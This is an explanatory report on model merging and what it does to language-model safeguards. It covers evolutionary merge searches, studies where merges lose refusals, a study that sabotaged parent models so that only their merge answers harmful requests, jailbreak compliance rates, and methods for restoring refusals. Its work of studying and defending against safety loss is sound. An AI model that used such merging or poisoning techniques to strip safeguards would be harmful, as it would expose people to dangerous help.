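The largest models in these experiments come from VIDRAFT, a company in Seoul. *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes merged models with 4 to 35 billion weights, some of them made from other Darwin models. The best-known, Darwin-27B-Opus, combines Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with a variant of it that someone had fine-tuned on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model.

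Fourteen numbers describe each Darwin recipe. They set the proportions for different kinds of component and for six blocks of layers, and how many of each parent's changes to keep. One of them sets how closely the recipe follows a diagnostic the program runs, which compares how each part of a parent responds to reasoning prompts and to everyday conversation.

The search has two phases, each with its own fitness function. In the first, the program evolves a population of 50 recipes for 20 rounds, using a substitute score that takes little compute and doesn't require building the models. In the second, it builds models from a few of the most promising recipes and tests them on reasoning benchmarks. The recipes it found mostly kept the first parent's attention components, which move information between words, and took the second parent's feed-forward components, which process each word separately.

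The table compares three Darwin models from successive generations with their parents. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and CLIcK tests knowledge of Korean language and culture.

| Child | Generation | Test | First parent | Second parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin-27B-Opus | 1 | GPQA Diamond | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Darwin-27B-KR | 2 | CLIcK | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.6 |
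| Darwin-4B-Genesis | 3 | GPQA Diamond | 85.0 | not listed | about 60 |

The score of 86.9 per cent placed Darwin-27B-Opus among the top six models on a public leaderboard in April 2026, but it is hard to interpret because of how VIDRAFT obtained it. According to the model's description page, FINAL-Bench's *Darwin 27B Opus*, the model first answered 148 of the 198 questions correctly, or 74.7 per cent. The testers then retested the model only on the 50 questions it had got wrong, generating eight new answers to each and taking a majority vote, with an extra check when the vote was close. This added 24 correct answers.

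The procedure uses the answer key to pick out the questions answered wrongly, and only those are retried, so the retries could raise the score but never lower it. Since each question has four options, guessing at random on the 50 retries would have added about 12 correct answers. Kim and colleagues say they tested all models under identical settings, but the page describes retries only for the child, and the 85.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B matches its leaderboard score.

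Even at face value, the child beat its better parent by less than two questions. A plain average of the parents scored 86.1, so the search improved on that by a similarly small amount. Across nine benchmarks, the child averaged 78.6 per cent and its better parent 77.6. The child beat both parents on eight of them, most clearly on a test of school science, and scored between them on a broad test of academic knowledge.

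The later generations are no easier to judge. Darwin-27B-KR beat its better parent by 0.9 points on a 200-question test, which again is less than two questions. Darwin-4B-Genesis appears to score 25 points below its Darwin parent, but the parent's 85.0 came from a majority vote over eight answers, and the child's score may not have. Scoring methods can make a difference of that size. Kim and colleagues report 85.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond for Darwin-31B-Opus, while the model's description page gives 66. A newer merge reached 88.89 per cent, but FINAL-Bench's *Darwin 28B Opus* calls the method a three-stage adaptive evaluation, so that figure is also hard to compare with ordinary scores.

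Kim and colleagues acknowledge that merging cannot recover a skill that both parents lack and brings little benefit when the parents have the same strengths and weaknesses. Their results show that people can merge capable models for several generations without ruining them, but not that the models improve steadily from one generation to the next.

### What the searches scored

None of these searches included refusal of harmful requests in its fitness function.

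| Search | What counted as fitness |
|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues | Correct answers, written in Japanese, to mathematics problems |
| Sakana AI, M2N2 | School mathematics and web shopping, with shared credit |
| Zhang and colleagues | Score on 200 questions from the target task or tasks |
| Hu and colleagues | Average of common sense, mathematics and truthfulness |
| Wang and colleagues, MERGEvolve | Score on 200 questions from the target task or tasks |
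| Kim and colleagues | A cheap substitute score, then reasoning benchmarks |

The truthfulness test used by Hu and colleagues is the closest to a safety test, but it measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so a model could score well on it and still explain how to make a weapon.

Suppose a search scores candidates only on mathematics. One candidate solves 52 per cent of the problems and refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, while another solves 53 per cent and refuses 20 per cent. The search keeps the second because it scores one point higher in mathematics, and would still keep it if the refusal rates were swapped. Such a search does not select for refusal, but that alone does not show that refusal was lost.

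Abilities that these teams measured but did not select for sometimes improved and sometimes declined. Sakana AI evolved an image generator using only Japanese captions, but it still worked with English ones, and it produced more similar pictures from the two languages than any of its parents did. The 52 per cent mathematics model of Akiba and colleagues averaged 70.5 across nine Japanese tests, compared with 66.1 for its Japanese parent. On one of the nine, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from the parent's 72.1 to 65.7, and the version with extra layers scored only 50.3.

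The search might weaken refusal more than other abilities that the fitness function does not score. If a cautious model declines some harmless test questions, the fitness function counts each refusal as a wrong answer, so candidates that refuse less gain a small advantage. Because winners become parents, these small changes could add up over the generations. Only tests on harmful requests can show whether they do. Akiba and colleagues state that their study did not cover alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend.

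Designers can change what a search selects for. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) adds a second goal to an M2N2-style search, rewarding models for having many zero weights as well as for doing the task well. Mergenetic also accepts several goals at once. A designer could add the refusal rate as another goal, or discard any candidate that refuses harmful requests less often than its parents do. Every candidate would then have to answer harmful requests as well as the task questions, so scoring, which already takes the most compute, would take even more.

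## Experiments on what merging does to safeguards

Merging could weaken a model's refusals without anyone noticing if nobody tests the result for safety, whether it comes from a single merge or from a search that scores merged models only on mathematics. Several teams have tested for this by giving merged models and their parents the same harmful requests. Merges of safe models mostly stayed safe. Merges with an unsafe parent usually scored between their parents on safety, but a few were less safe than any parent.

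### When all the parents are safe

In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of ordinary chat models from three families and gave each model 520 harmful requests. The Llama 2 parents gave harmful answers to 3.1 and 8.1 per cent of the requests, and the merged model to 1.9 per cent. For Llama 3, the figures were 1.0 and 1.9 per cent for the parents and 3.1 per cent for the merged model. The Mistral parents were much less safe, at 25.0 and 21.9 per cent, and their merged model fell between the two at 24.0 per cent. These merges were a control for the main experiment, in which the team sabotaged parent models so that each looked fairly safe alone but the merged model answered most harmful requests.

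A harmless parent model may damage safeguards more if the model it joins has weak refusals. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges from three instruction-tuned models, using four methods at five strengths. Each merge added either a mathematics adapter or the changes from a public variant that no longer refuses. They gave every model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers flagged it.

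Before merging, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 17 per cent of the requests, Qwen2.5-7B with 20 per cent and Mistral-7B with 48 per cent. Adding mathematics lowered the rate for Llama and Qwen at every strength, to as little as 7 and 9 per cent respectively. Ma and colleagues attribute most of this drop to scoring errors on requests for copyrighted text. For Mistral, both additions raised the rate, to between 51 and 65 per cent.

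Each of these merges added only one set of changes, so the results partly reflect the effects of fine-tuning. At full strength, task arithmetic with a single task vector reproduces the fine-tuned model. Mathematics training alone may have caused Mistral's loss of refusals.

Plainly worded requests are also an easy test. Attackers reword requests until a model complies, which is known as jailbreaking, and two models that look equally safe on a fixed list can differ greatly under attack. On a sample of 50 requests, one of the Qwen mathematics merges complied with 10 per cent when asked plainly and 28 per cent under an automated attack. The corresponding Llama merge went from 6 to 12 per cent. A merge based on Gemma-2-9B complied with the fewest plain requests, 2 per cent, but with 60 per cent under a different attack. The unmerged Gemma model complied with 64 per cent under that same attack,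 so merging did not cause the weakness.

### Two kinds of safety training in one model

Refusal is only one of the safety behaviors that developers train, and a merge can keep it while losing another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (July 2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. They trained one on CARES, a set of medical prompts, to grade the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 3. They trained the other on WildJailbreak, a much larger set, to refuse disguised harmful requests. Then they merged the two in equal shares.

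| Model | Harm level graded correctly (%) | Disguised attacks refused (%) | Harmless prompts not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept nearly all of the refusals but almost none of the grading. The merges would have looked successful in a test of refusal alone, although the merged models were also more likely than the base model to refuse harmless prompts.

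Choudhary and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to the size of the parents' weight changes. The refusing parent had about 29 times as much training data, and its task vector was four to five times as long in every layer (0.84 to 1.41, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grading parent). Averaging halves both vectors, but half of the refusing parent's is still at least 0.42 in every layer, which is longer than the grading parent's was before the merge. TIES widens the gap because it keeps the largest changes and uses them to set the sign. It resolved 73.5 per cent of the sign conflicts in the refusing parent's favour.

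The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the parents' changes to the weights did not oppose each other overall.

To test the explanation, the team retrained the refusing parent on only 9,000 examples, as many as the grading parent had. The number of large weight changes fell about fortyfold. If the size of the changes fully explained the collapse, grading should have recovered, but accuracy was 10.5 per cent with averaging and SLERP and 0.4 per cent with TIES. Only the combination of DARE and TIES produced the predicted result, with grading accuracy rising to 20.0 per cent and refusals falling to 29.2 per cent. The size of the changes therefore matters for at least one method, but it can't explain the collapse by itself.

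The parents' conflicting training may partly explain the result. One had learned to respond to a harmful prompt with a grade and the other with a refusal, and no single reply can do both. Guessing among four levels would get about 25 per cent right, so models that score below 13 per cent are probably often not giving a grade at all. The base model scored 0.3 per cent, presumably because nobody had taught it the format. A merged model might fail this test and still distinguish mild harm from serious harm internally. The experiment also covers just one pair of parents and one very small model, merged only in equal shares.

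### When one parent is unsafe

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, were the first to measure systematically how an unsafe parent model affects the safety of a merged model. They paired Mistral-7B with MAmmoTH-2, a science and mathematics model, and Llama-3-8B with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model. In each pair, the general chat model refused most harmful requests, while the specialist refused far fewer. They gave each model 1,733 harmful prompts and used a classifier to count the safe answers.

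The table shows their results with TIES. They chose the settings in three ways: trying many combinations, an evolutionary search (of the kind Akiba and colleagues introduced) scored only on subject questions, and the same search with safety examples added.

| Model | Mistral pair: safe answers (%) | Mistral pair: science accuracy (%) | Llama pair: safe answers (%) | Llama pair: biology accuracy (%) |
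|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat parent | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist parent | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| Merge, many settings tried | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| Merge, search on subject questions | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Merge, search on subject and safety | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

The paper's subtitle, *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, slightly overstates these results. Most of the merges were safer than the specialist, and the Llama merges were much closer in safety to the safe parent than to the unsafe one. But the search on subject questions made the Mistral merge slightly less safe than either parent. The effect was much larger with three parents. Mistral gave safe answers to 91.6 per cent of the prompts, WizardMath to 80.0 per cent and MAmmoTH-2 to 65.0 per cent, while the searched merge gave safe answers to only 49.1 per cent with TIES and 48.3 per cent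 with DARE and TIES.

So a search that ignores safety can produce a model less safe than any of its parents, though it does not always do so. The quality of the subject questions seems to matter. Hammoud and colleagues had used the models themselves to write those questions. When they used real biology questions instead, the Llama merge found without safety data gave 89.7 per cent safe answers, up from 79.8.

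Their remedy was to treat safety as one more skill for the search to preserve. They used a model without safeguards to write harmful questions, put them to the parents, and kept the refusals as model answers. The search then minimised a combined loss:

total loss = loss on safety examples + α × loss on subject examples

With α at 0.3, this raised the three-parent merges to 76.6 and 81.1 per cent safe answers. Any loss of accuracy was very small, and in several cases accuracy improved. Raising α to 1 in the Llama pair reduced safe answers to 88.9 per cent without improving performance in biology. The method can only preserve refusals that some parent already has, so it does not help when every parent is unsafe.

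In Ma and colleagues' merges, the damage grew with the unsafe parent's share. At a strength of 0.2, adding the changes from the variant that no longer refuses raised Qwen's compliance only from 20 to 26 per cent. Its compliance was 46 per cent at 0.6 and 61 per cent at full strength. Llama's reached 54 per cent. The choice among the four merging methods made almost no difference.

In the Gemma experiment, by contrast, the merged models refused more than 80 per cent of attacks even though one parent refused fewer than 1 per cent. This is probably because the refusals were in the refusing parent's task vector, which was the larger of the two. In the Llama and Mistral pairs, the safe chat model was the starting point for the merge and had no task vector, so every change came from the specialist. Whether an unsafe parent makes the merged model unsafe depends on what the other parents contribute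 to the sum of task vectors. A safeguard that only one of many parents has is also diluted, as in Kozodoi and colleagues' merges of five models.

### Merging a tuned model back towards its base

Some people merge an instruction-tuned model with its base model, which has had little or no safety training. One reason is that instruction tuning makes models overconfident. On a set of hard science questions, it raised the average confidence of Gemma models from about 40 per cent to over 90, with no matching gain in accuracy. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that mixing in some of the base model reduces this overconfidence. The mixtures can also be more accurate than either parent. On one broad test of knowledge, a Gemma-3-12B mixture scored 44.3 per cent, compared with 42.4 for the base model and 39.8 for the tuned one.

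To see what this does to safety, they tested nine mixtures for each of two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the tuned version's share ranging from 10 to 90 per cent. They used ToxiGen, a test on hateful content where higher scores are safer, and WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge where lower scores are safer. The table also gives Gemma's score for following instructions.

| Share of tuned model | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Gemma: instructions | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
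|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Mixing just 10 per cent of the base model into the tuned Gemma removed about two thirds of the safety gain that tuning had produced on ToxiGen, while its instruction-following score fell by one point. In Qwen, the same step removed the entire safety gain. These sudden drops could partly reflect the test, because the Gemma base and its first three mixtures all score 43.2, which suggests that ToxiGen distinguishes poorly between weak models.

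Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that the loss creates no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model. They call the base a "safety floor" because, in their view, a merge between it and its tuned version is inherently at least as safe as the base.

Their own results don't fully support this. All nine Qwen mixtures scored below the Qwen base on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma mixtures scored higher than both parents on hazardous knowledge, by up to 2.6 points over the base. These differences are small and some may be chance, but "inherently" is a claim about every such merge, and averaging does not guarantee it. Neither test measures refusal. A model can know the answers to questions about pathogens and still decline to help someone make one, and these scores would not show whether merging had changed that.

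The bigger problem with the argument is that it compares only safety scores, and a capable model with weak safeguards is more dangerous than an incapable model with equally weak ones. The argument would have this problem even if every mixture scored exactly as well as the base. The Gemma base follows only 19 per cent of instructions, so it is a poor assistant for any purpose, including a harmful one. The 90 per cent mixture follows 76 per cent, and it solves 55 per cent of a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 16 per cent for the base.

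The argument is stronger for people who want a capable model without safeguards. They already have easier ways to get one, so mixing base and tuned weights adds little to their options. The argument is less reassuring about someone who merges for better calibration and publishes the result without realising how much safety has been lost.

Once a third model joins the merge, the floor no longer applies, because the new parent brings abilities the base never had. Akiba and colleagues' merge solved 52 per cent of Japanese mathematics problems that its base almost always failed. In Hammoud and colleagues' Llama pair, every merge beat both parents at biology, while safe answers fell from 97.9 per cent in the chat parent to between 79.8 and 92.6 per cent in the merges that used no safety data. The gain over the specialist parent was only about two points, and the specialist was less safe than the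 merges. Still, ability rose while safeguards weakened, in a field where some knowledge is hazardous.

The three-parent search produced a merge much less safe than its least safe parent, so even that parent's safety is not a floor for such merges. However, *Will it Merge?* (2026) found that fine-tuned knowledge survives merging better when the base model already knew something about the subject, and that more is lost on tasks the base did badly. Dangerous abilities that are entirely new to the base may therefore carry over poorly, although none of these experiments tested dangerous abilities directly.

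### Merging to restore safeguards

Merging can also repair safeguards. If fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, its owner can merge in weights from a safer related model. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) presented an early version of this idea, mixing a specialist model's task vector with that of a general model trained for safety. By July 2026, merging was a dominant approach to repairing models after fine-tuning, according to *TRACE* (2026).

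Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair only the layers that need it. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate adapter on a few hundred to a few thousand examples of safe replies to harmful requests. This needs doing only once for each base model.
2. For each layer of the specialist, compare the direction of its weight changes with the direction in which safety training had moved that layer.
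3. If the two directions differ by more than a set threshold, merge that layer with the same layer of the safe adapter. Leave the other layers alone.

They tested it on four models that they had fine-tuned on ordinary school mathematics problems.

| Model | Harmful answers, original (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After repair (%) | Mathematics, fine-tuned (%) | Mathematics, repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
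| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

Three of the four repaired models were safer than the originals, which is possible because the safe adapter adds new safety training. Results on biomedical questions were similar. For choosing layers, the direction of the weight change was a much better guide than its size. Choosing layers by how far their weights had moved reduced the Llama-3.1 model's mathematics score to 42.1 per cent, and the model still gave harmful answers to 17.4 per cent of requests. Some layers may have changed a lot because the model was learning mathematics.

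A newer method addresses the opposite risk, that a repair which works for one specialist model harms another. In *EnchTable*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a fine-tuned coding model gave unsafe answers 80.2 per cent of the time, a mathematics model 47.1 per cent and a medical model 8.3 per cent. Adding a standard safety task vector reduced the first two rates to 2.0 and 4.2 per cent, but raised the medical model's to 23.3. EnchTable extracts the safety vector through training meant to keep it separate from other skills, then scales it in each part of the model to limit interference. This cut the medical model's rate to 0.2 per cent, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method, which also had much lower accuracy on medical questions.

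A filter that repairs a merge with one unsafe parent may fail with another. Ma and colleagues built a filter that removes, before a merge, the part of a parent's changes that lies along a direction associated with refusal. When they merged Qwen with the variant that no longer refuses, the filter reduced compliance with harmful requests from 46 to 18 per cent and left the merged model's mathematical performance unchanged. With another unsafe parent, whose makers had removed its refusals by a different method, compliance barely moved, from 47 to 45 per cent. The filter also could not make a model more robust than its base, and Mistral remained easy to attack. SafeMERGE did about as well as the filter in the same tests.

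According to *SafeGene* (2026), repairs by merging are also limited because they often apply a correction of fixed strength. In November 2026, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* proposed a method closely related to merging, which writes the base model's refusal direction into a fine-tuned model's weights. The paper offers evidence that this direction changes little across variants of the same base model, which would help explain why repairs that use a related model work.

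It is hard to say which repair is best. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty methods and note that researchers typically test each one on their own damaged model and score the answers in their own way. A high refusal rate can also come from a model that refuses harmless prompts, so Seth and colleagues separately score refusals of prompts that sound alarming but are harmless.

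### How merging compares with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning threatened safeguards before merging became popular, and on the available evidence it does at least as much damage as merging. Djuhera and colleagues trained models only on school mathematics, and in two of four cases harmful answers roughly doubled or rose even more. Wu and colleagues found that unsafe answers rose by up to 77 percentage points. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that developers often test safety only on the original model.

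The two cannot be ranked precisely because the tests differed. Hammoud and colleagues did test specialists and merges on the same prompts. OpenBioLLM gave unsafe answers to 51.7 per cent of them, and merging it with the Llama chat model reduced this to between 4 and 20 per cent, depending on the method. The merged models were therefore safer than the specialist but less safe than the chat model.

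Much of the damage that fine-tuning does to safeguards is shallow. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a short round of fine-tuning on harmless examples left one version of Llama-3.1-8B complying with 85.7 per cent of harmful requests. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate to zero, and 50 were enough after much longer fine-tuning. Placing a fixed piece of text before the reply, without changing the weights, reduced the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent. The model had evidently kept most of what it needed in order to refuse. If merging does the same sort of damage, as the success of the repairs suggests, a developer who tests a merge and finds weak refusals can fix them with little effort.

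That depends on somebody running the test, and merging makes the test easier to skip. Fine-tuning requires a dataset, which its owner can inspect, and usually involves some testing. A person can merge two downloaded models without knowing how either was trained or whether one of them no longer refuses harmful requests.

Merging may be the greater threat to gaps in a model's knowledge, since it might fill a gap without anyone having the dangerous text. None of these teams ran the direct test, which would be to merge a model trained on filtered data with a relative trained on the unfiltered data and then measure the merged model's knowledge.

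## Merged models in public repositories and in use

Researchers made the merges in the experiments described so far, choosing the parent models and stopping once they had their results. Most merges by other people are on Hugging Face, where users upload model variants and can name the models they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the public records of 1.86 million models there to build family trees.

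The study used metadata, the short structured labels attached to each model. One kind of label records a model's parent and whether the uploader made the child by fine-tuning, training an adapter, merging or quantization. Quantization stores the same weights with fewer digits to save memory. A quantized copy has learned nothing new, and people make a great many of them to run models on home computers.

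IBM's Granite 3.1 family is a typical small one, with 147 members in five generations. The base model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own.

Long lines of descent are unusual. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a model fine-tuned from it, 40,922 chains of two such links and 10,965 chains of three. Since each fine-tune in this count has one parent, about 21 per cent of fine-tunes come from a model that was already a fine-tune, and about 6 per cent have two or more fine-tunes above them. Some models are nearly 40 generations below their base. That figure includes links of every kind, so it doesn't mean that anyone has merged models 40 times in a row, and it follows only the first parent listed for a merged model.

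Laufer and colleagues report that merges are considerably rarer than the other kinds of variant, but give no total. Goddard and colleagues, whose toolkit was used to make many of them, wrote in early 2024 that people had merged thousands of models. That is a small number on a site with millions of models, but far more than all the merges in published experiments on safeguards.

### What changes between parent and child

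Laufer and colleagues treated the metadata as DNA and measured how much of it related models share. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because siblings are two steps apart and a child is only one step from its parent. The children must therefore be changing in the same direction. These changes are in the metadata, so they show how people publish models but reveal little about how the models behave.

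The child model had a different licence from its parent in 14.98 per cent of 320,065 links, or about 48,000, and the changes were mostly from restrictive to permissive licences. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a variant to include the agreement. When a Gemma variant changed licence, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues suspect that the habits of the open-source community outweigh the fear of legal action.

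A derivative's model card, the page that describes the model to users, is on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half the length. A search for phrases such as "automatically generated" found them in the cards of about 30 per cent of derivatives, all of them fine-tunes or adapters. The search probably missed automatic cards for merges, because MergeKit's generated descriptions use different wording.

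Model cards with little detail are a bigger problem for merging than for fine-tuning, because someone who merges four variants depends on four cards. Each card is likely to contain less information than its parent model's card about what the model was trained to do or refuse.

### How merges join the trees

Merging two distantly related models turns their family tree into a network, and merging models from separate families joins those families. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparison of related models partly for this reason. They suggest that nearly every model on the site could eventually belong to one connected network if merging becomes popular enough.

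Such a change could come suddenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a random network, the first links between families create only small clusters. Once the number of links passes half the number of families, one giant cluster forms and begins to absorb the others.

Real merges are far from random because the parents usually need a common base. Most merges therefore connect two branches of one family, which doesn't help form the giant cluster. The exceptions may often result from incomplete records. Laufer and colleagues could link models only where an uploader had declared a connection, so two variants of one base can appear unrelated if one uploader didn't name the base. Even in a connected record, a model can be linked to thousands of others through a merged model that nobody has ever run, and a path between two models doesn't mean that any particular ability or fault has passed from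 one to the other.

### Counting variants in 2026

Laufer and colleagues' snapshot is now well out of date. Hugging Face's live listing, *Models*, showed 3,192,960 public models, about 70 per cent more than they studied. The company publishes seasonal reports on the site. The latest, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), is from 30 November.

Much of the growth comes from variants of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 of them in its spring report. The count was 151,448 in the summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, with 180 to 210 new variants a day. It was over 170,000 in the autumn report, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Alibaba itself puts the number at more than 300,000, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

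Few of these variants are known to be merges. A dataset on Hugging Face, *hf derivatives monthly*, sorts the derivatives of twenty organisations by type. Four of the largest are:

| Maker of the base model | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantized copies | Other | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 1,761 | 0 |
| Google | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 218 | 0 |
| Black Forest Labs | 37,779 | 812 | 211 | 21 | 0 |
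| Meta | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 | 940 | 0 |

The table shows zero merges for all twenty organisations, which can't be right, because VIDRAFT's Darwin models are merges of Qwen variants and are on the site. The program that filled in the table evidently did not recognise merges, which may be missing altogether or counted in another column. If every entry under "other" were a merge, merges would make up 1.3 per cent of Qwen's derivatives and 2.4 per cent of Meta's, but the table does not rule out higher shares.

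The totals in the table can be misleading because they include adapters, which are small files that do nothing without the base model. Seven in ten of the Qwen derivatives are adapters, as are nearly all the derivatives of models from Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter count. It follows about 1,500 prominent language models and includes a derivative only if its label names one of them as the base and it has more than five downloads. It excludes copies repackaged for home computers. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Some spam still got past the filter and accounted for most of an unusual spike in June 2024.

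Qwen's dominance makes merging easier, because people who fine-tune the same Qwen model produce variants that can be merged, even if they didn't intend to. But Qwen models come in different sizes, and variants of the 4-billion-weight model can't be averaged with variants of the 27-billion-weight one.

### Most models have almost no users

Both the spring and summer reports found that a small minority of models on the site gets nearly all the downloads. In the summer report, as described by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of models accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. The spring report put only about half of models below 200. That leaves about one million models with 200 or more downloads in spring, but only about 430,000 in summer. Lifetime downloads can't fall, so the two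 reports probably counted differently.

The typical public merge has therefore probably been tried only by its maker and a few other people, so the number of variants alone is weak evidence of how much danger they pose. Variants still matter, because some of the most popular models are variants. Hugging Face reports that developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 39 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022. Many of these developers adapt or compress other people's models, and so help decide which versions ordinary users run.

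Programs have started uploading too. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, 凤凰网 reports. Repositories there include datasets and small web applications as well as models, and the figure doesn't show how many were merges or how closely a person supervised the agent. A finished model that a coding agent uploaded at someone's request would be counted the same way as one from an automated pipeline left running for a month. Still, the figure is the clearest sign in these records that a person no longer handles every upload directly.

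### Variants published without safeguards

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) gives the largest count of such variants, identifying 8,608 repositories of language models that someone had modified to weaken or remove their safeguards. The number of distinct models is probably much smaller, because people often publish the same model in several formats and sizes, and more than half of the repositories used a file format meant for home computers. Downloads were concentrated here as well, with the top 5 per cent of uploaders receiving over 60 per cent.

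Three of the 21 trending models visible in one view of Hugging Face's listing had names indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The listing showed about 2.2 million downloads for one of them, 1.7 million for another and 27,000 for the third. One of the three is an image generator. One page on one day is too small a sample to show how common such models are.

Neither count separates merges from other variants. One of the three trending models has "fusion" in its name, which may or may not mean that it is a merge. Safeguard-free models that have become parents could be counted by checking the declared parents of public merges, but this would undercount them because some uploaders don't declare every parent. Hitit and colleagues found at least one safeguard-free model easily enough when collecting public variants to merge.

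So the second claim, that merged models can lose their parents' safeguards, is plausible for public repositories, where the models needed for such merges are available and popular. It is not known how often people merge them by accident, which would make merging a problem in its own right.

### The merges that crowded a leaderboard

Merging had its most visible success on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in the winter of 2023–24. The leaderboard ranked open-weight models by their average score on six public tests, which covered science questions, everyday situations, general knowledge, common misconceptions, ambiguous pronouns and school mathematics. Mistral-7B had come out in September 2023, and Mistral's share of new derivative models peaked at 57 per cent in December, by Lambert and Brand's count. Hobbyists therefore had many compatible models that were small enough to merge on an ordinary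 computer.

Maxime Labonne, who writes tutorials on language models, made Marcoro14-7B-slerp to demonstrate MergeKit in a January 2024 article, *Merge Large Language Models with mergekit*. He used SLERP to combine Marcoroni-7B-v3, a variant of Mistral-7B, with Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1, which was already a merge of 14 models. The new model averaged 73.0 and was for a time the best model of its size on the leaderboard. The two rounds of merging had combined more than a dozen models, none of which Labonne had trained for the purpose.

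Others merged the highest-scoring models again. This collective process was close to an evolutionary search, with leaderboard scores as the fitness function and people merging the models by hand. The later gains were small. Hu and colleagues found an average gain of 0.57 points along part of one line of Mistral merges, which is hardly more than noise. Given the number of questions in the six tests, the standard error of a model's average score is roughly 0.4 points, although the error in comparing two closely related models would be smaller.

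Developers could also raise a model's leaderboard score by training it, deliberately or carelessly, on the test questions, which were public. Merging would pass some of that advantage on to the new model, and the person doing the merge might not know. Choosing parent models by their leaderboard scores would favour those trained on the test questions. The top of the ranking is therefore poor evidence that merging produced better models. The controlled experiments, which found gains of about a point, are a better guide to what a typical merge achieves.

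None of the leaderboard's six tests measured whether a model refused harmful requests, so a hobbyist could reach the top without ever testing how the model responded to one.

Hugging Face let users hide merges from its leaderboard, and in June 2024 it replaced the leaderboard's six tests with harder ones. It closed the leaderboard in March 2025. People had made the many Mistral merges largely in response to this one leaderboard, and it is hard to say how many people used them for anything else.

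### DeepSeek-R1T Chimera

In April 2025, TNG, a consulting firm in Munich, released a much larger merge that combined two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 reasons at length before it answers, while V3-0324 is a general chat model that answers more briefly. R1 was better at difficult problems, but its long reasoning took more time and computing power. TNG wanted a model with R1's ability and shorter reasoning.

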